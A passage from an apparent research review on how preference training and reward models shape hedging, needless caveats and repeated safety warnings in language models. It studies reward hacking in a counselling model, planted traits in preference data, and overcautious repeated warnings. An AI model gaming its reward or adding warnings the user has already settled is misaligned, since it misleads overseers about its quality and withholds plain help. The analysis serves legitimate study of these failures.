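In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency with numerical confidence scores. They gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score between 0 and 3 and the other with a score between 7 and 10. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the dataset marked the answer as worse. Chat models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before.

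If rewards like these are typical, preference training should make models hedge less often on short factual answers. That fits Sadi and colleagues' results, in which five models left three quarters of their factual errors unhedged. But the walnut warning doesn't express doubt about the assistant's claims, so penalizing doubt may not reduce it.

### A model that hedged more after DPO

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues found the opposite in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They trained it by DPO on pairs of answers that another model, GPT-4V, had rated. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hedge.

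| Benchmark | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 79 | 98 |
| Object HalBench | 77 | 100 |
| MMHal-Bench | 11 | 55 |

GPT-4V's ratings already favoured hedging. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. But 60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected ones contained at least one hedge. Much of the difference therefore came from answers that hedged repeatedly. After DPO, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

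The increase is large, but the list of hedges includes words that often express no doubt, such as "relatively", "indicating" and "slightly", as in "the cup is slightly to the left of the plate". The counts for the trained model are also not adjusted for length, and longer answers have more room for hedges.

The counts also don't show for certain that GPT-4V's preferences caused the increase. Liang and colleagues also developed a method that chooses preferred answers by how well the image supports them, and the preferred answers contained almost exactly as many hedges as the rejected ones (1.02 times). A good test would be to train the same model on each set of preferences and compare the hedging afterwards, but their hedging counts cover only the model trained on GPT-4V's ratings.

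On AMBER, the untrained model described things that weren't in the picture in 35.6% of its answers, compared with 32.7% for the version trained on GPT-4V's ratings and 17.2% for the version trained on image support. The extra hedging in the GPT-4V version therefore came with only a small improvement in accuracy, while training on image support produced a much bigger one.

In a separate test, Liang and colleagues rewrote 96 answers, for example changing "It is empty" to "It appears to be empty". Three newer AI judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored the rewritten answers 0.17 to 0.20 higher on average. But the rewriting also added an opening phrase about the image and a sentence of filler, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from hedging.

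### Who rated the answers, and what the hedge was for

The studies differ in the source of the preferences and in the kind of hedge:

| Study | Source of the preferences | Wording | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Preference datasets, and a reward model trained on them | Doubt about a short answer | Small penalty in the data, large one in the reward model |
| Fein and colleagues | Five reward models | Doubt about a short answer | Penalty |
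| Leng and colleagues | Several reward models | A low confidence score | Penalty |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-4V | Hedged details in answers about images | Apparent bonus |

Only one study found an apparent bonus. It was also the only one to use an AI judge's ratings directly and the only one about images. Either or both of these differences could explain why its result conflicts with the others.

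Bharadwaj and colleagues help separate them, because they had people, reward models and AI judges compare the same pairs of answers. They used a model to rewrite each answer to have more of one feature, such as length or vagueness, while keeping the rest similar. A vague answer made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, it might say that exercise "supports health" where the other answer explained how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes.

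Reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. They favoured vague answers far more than people did, and AI judges also favoured them more. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, and length was one of the two features on which AI judges differed most from people. Ratings therefore differ depending on whether they come from people, reward models or AI judges, at least for features related to hedging.

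The kind of wording probably matters as well. All four reward models in that study were trained on preference data from the developer Skywork, and three of the five that Fein and colleagues tested were newer Skywork models. Skywork's reward models rewarded vagueness in one study and penalised open doubt in the other. The comparison is rough because the versions and training data differ, but a general tendency to reward or penalise caution wouldn't produce both results.

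One possible explanation is that these rewards favour answers that sound assured and are hard to fault. "I'm not entirely sure" makes an answer sound less assured. A vaguer claim such as "The man appears to be waiting" is harder to prove wrong than "The man is waiting", and it doesn't make the whole answer sound uncertain. The walnut warning would also do well, since it is true and the assistant states it flatly. If so, preference training would discourage hedges on short answers while encouraging safety disclaimers, which is roughly the pattern Sadi and colleagues found. But none of these studies compared the rewards for the same answer with and without a safety disclaimer, so this remains a guess.

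A warning also makes an answer longer, which could raise or lower its score. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between right and wrong answers to maths problems, and varied the length of the right ones. The oldest model did better when the right answer was wordy. Several newer ones did worse, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for an earlier preference for long answers.

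Rewards based on human preferences, like those from AI judges, can encourage bad habits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. During training, another model read samples of the replies and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. These included asking several questions at once and ending with a question that offers two options, though neither has much to do with hedging.

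### Denying what nobody said

Irrelevant distinctions may have a different origin. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) discusses sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation," a kind of self-correction that classical rhetoric calls epanorthosis. He argues that models overuse it partly because they learn from a lot of promotional writing, but mainly because preference training rewards confident and emphatic phrasing.

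Boggia compared text by three Claude models with human writing in seven genres. In speeches, the models used the construction about twice as often as people did (33.5 times per 10,000 words against 14.9), but in informal answers to questions they used it much less often (1.3 against 8.2). The other five genres showed no clear difference. The differences in speeches and informal answers are borderline, and Boggia notes that neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once.

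If preference training rewarded the construction equally in every genre, the models should also have overused it in answers to questions, the genre closest to ordinary chatbot use. A reward that varies by genre could still explain the results. But every text came from models that had already been through preference training, so the comparison can't show what that training changed, and Boggia calls his explanation inferential. Someone could test it by counting how often the same model uses the construction before and after preference training.

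### Rating one reply at a time

Another possible cause is that raters usually judge a single reply. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, by Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, uses the example "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" A chatbot could ask about the outfit and the dress code, or it could write a long answer covering many possible outfits and events. The paper calls the long answer a hedge, a broader use of the word than in the studies of phrases that express doubt.

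They conjecture that a rater who sees only the next reply undervalues the question, because its benefit comes later, while the long answer looks more helpful straight away. In their tests, GPT-4 usually answered directly even when important information was missing. They judged that more than 23% of 600 real requests lacked such information. These results show that the problem exists, but not that single-reply ratings cause it. The fall in follow-up questions after DPO in *Grounding Gaps* also fits the conjecture, but other features of the ratings could explain it.

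For repeated caveats, it matters more whether the rater sees the earlier turns, which can show that a warning is redundant. But seeing them may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues used a reward model that scored each reply together with the conversation before it, yet as they trained the counselling model, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. They then had the model write up to four replies in each conversation with a simulated patient, so that its own repeated phrases would appear in the history. The reward kept rising while the model's results on a separate counselling test eventually got worse, much as they had before. Training on longer conversations apparently doesn't prevent these problems if the reward model gives too little weight to the earlier turns.

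*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with longer conversations. In its benchmark, a model answers the same request twice, once with no prior conversation and once at the end of a conversation on related topics. GPT-4.1 then judges which answer is better. A score below 50 means the model usually did worse in the conversation. A version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, scored 35.0 after DPO on single messages only. Adding 20,000 conversations to the preference data raised the score to 44.2 and barely changed the model's results on tests of general knowledge and instruction following.

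Because the rest of the training was the same, this is good evidence that multi-turn preference data improve answers in conversation, but weaker evidence about common ground. The last request in each conversation makes sense without the earlier ones, so a model that ignored the history would score about 50. Olmo may have improved simply because earlier turns interfere less with its answers. A model has to use an earlier turn to drop the walnut warning for the right reason, and a better overall score doesn't show that it has learned to do that.

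### Rewarding caution only when it is needed

Some researchers have changed what they reward and then measured the model's behaviour, which is better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished models. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on maths problems. Ordinary training of this kind, which rewards only right answers, made their models more likely to attempt an answer when a problem was incomplete. In their version, an expert model removed one or two conditions from some problems. On these incomplete problems, the model being trained received a reward of 1 for asking, discussing, hedging or refusing, and 0 for attempting an answer.

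They then tested the models on maths conversations like those of Laban and colleagues, in which the details arrive gradually.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Ordinary training (%) | ICPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.4 | 47.2 | 55.4 |

The average improvement over ordinary training is about 22%, which is substantial. Wang and colleagues describe it as 75%, but that is the average improvement over the untrained models.

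ICPO shows that a reward can make a model's caution depend on whether information is missing. But the reward doesn't require the model to identify the missing detail, so a general "I can't be certain" gets as much reward as a good question. When a problem is complete, a right answer gets the full reward even with a needless caveat. An assistant trained this way might learn to ask about allergies before suggesting walnuts, but the reward would not train it to stop warning the host after she had answered.

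Leng and colleagues also made a reward depend on circumstances. In one of their methods, the model states its confidence, s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward becomes

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − ½)

where r̂ is the reward for the answer without the confidence score, and r̄ is a running average of recent rewards. If an answer's reward is 0.5 above the average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.4. If it is 0.5 below the average, the same confidence costs 0.4. Models trained with this reward stated confidence levels that matched their accuracy better than ordinary preference training did, and they answered about as accurately or more so. A reward for warnings could work in the same way, with a bonus when a risk is still open and a penalty when the conversation has settled it.

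### Finding and removing unwanted habits

Developers can also look for unwanted habits in the preference data before training. Bhalla and colleagues compare preferred and rejected answers using features of a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. If a concept is much more common in the preferred answers, the model will probably learn it, even if the raters didn't mean to reward it. They found several undesirable signals in Dolci, a widely used open dataset. A model was also easier to trick into breaking its safety rules after training on Dolci's preferences.

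They tested ways to suppress such habits by planting some deliberately. They rewrote the training data for 5% of the prompts so that the preferred answers showed a trait such as cheerfulness, formality or overconfidence, and Llama 3.1 8B duly learned it. Then they repeated the preference training with one of four changes, which for walnut warnings would work roughly like this:

- Filtering removes the warnings, or the examples that contain them, from the training data.
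- Inoculation adds an instruction to include a warning during training and removes that instruction afterwards. The model can attribute the warnings to the instruction and needn't learn them as a general habit.
- Steering pushes the model's internal activity towards giving warnings during training, so that it has less to gain from learning to give them itself.
- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer contains a warning.

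All four usually reduced the planted traits substantially, although filtering was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer, such as tone. This is strong evidence that preference data can create a habit and that developers can stop a model from learning it. The planted traits did not include needless caveats.

Reducing warnings in general would also be the wrong aim. A penalty equal to β for every warning would lower the rate from 5% to 1.9% in the settled conversation, but from 20% to 8.4% in the unsettled one. The model would drop far more useful warnings than needless ones. A company that wants fewer caveats, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3 Instant, could make the same mistake if it measured only the total. The penalty has to apply only to warnings about risks the user has already dealt with, and identifying those requires reading the conversation.

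Correcting a reward model can also have side effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a reward model on extra pairs in which the rejected answer was vague, wordy or otherwise flawed. The reward model's disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but its disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs that penalised the counselling model's known bad habits. When they retrained the counselling model with the corrected reward, it developed mostly different bad habits. They got better results by adding penalties during training as new habits appeared.

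A narrower change by Fein and colleagues caused fewer problems. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models scored plain wording higher when they could identify the right answer and hedged wording higher when they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The researchers didn't train a chat model with the corrected rewards, so it is unknown whether one would hedge more sensibly.

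### Testing the reward on a settled point

None of these studies measured whether a model repeats a caveat after the user has settled the point. They counted hedges, scored whole answers or tracked other habits. The convention training by Hua and colleagues comes closer because its preferences depended on what had come up earlier, but those preferences concerned how to refer to things.

A researcher could easily test a reward model directly by having it score the same final answer with and without the allergy warning, in both the settled and unsettled versions of the walnut conversation. Let d be the reward with the warning minus the reward without it. According to the formula, training multiplies the odds of a warning by exp(d/β).

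If d is positive and about the same in both versions, the reward is a fixed bonus like the one in the first table, and it at least partly causes the repeated warnings. If d is positive in the unsettled version and negative in the settled one, the reward trains the model to keep track of what has been settled. With values of β and −β, for example, the model would warn 40% of the time when the risk is open and about 2% when the host has ruled it out. A model that kept repeating the warning despite such a reward must have learned to do so elsewhere, perhaps from example conversations in which the assistant always adds a warning.
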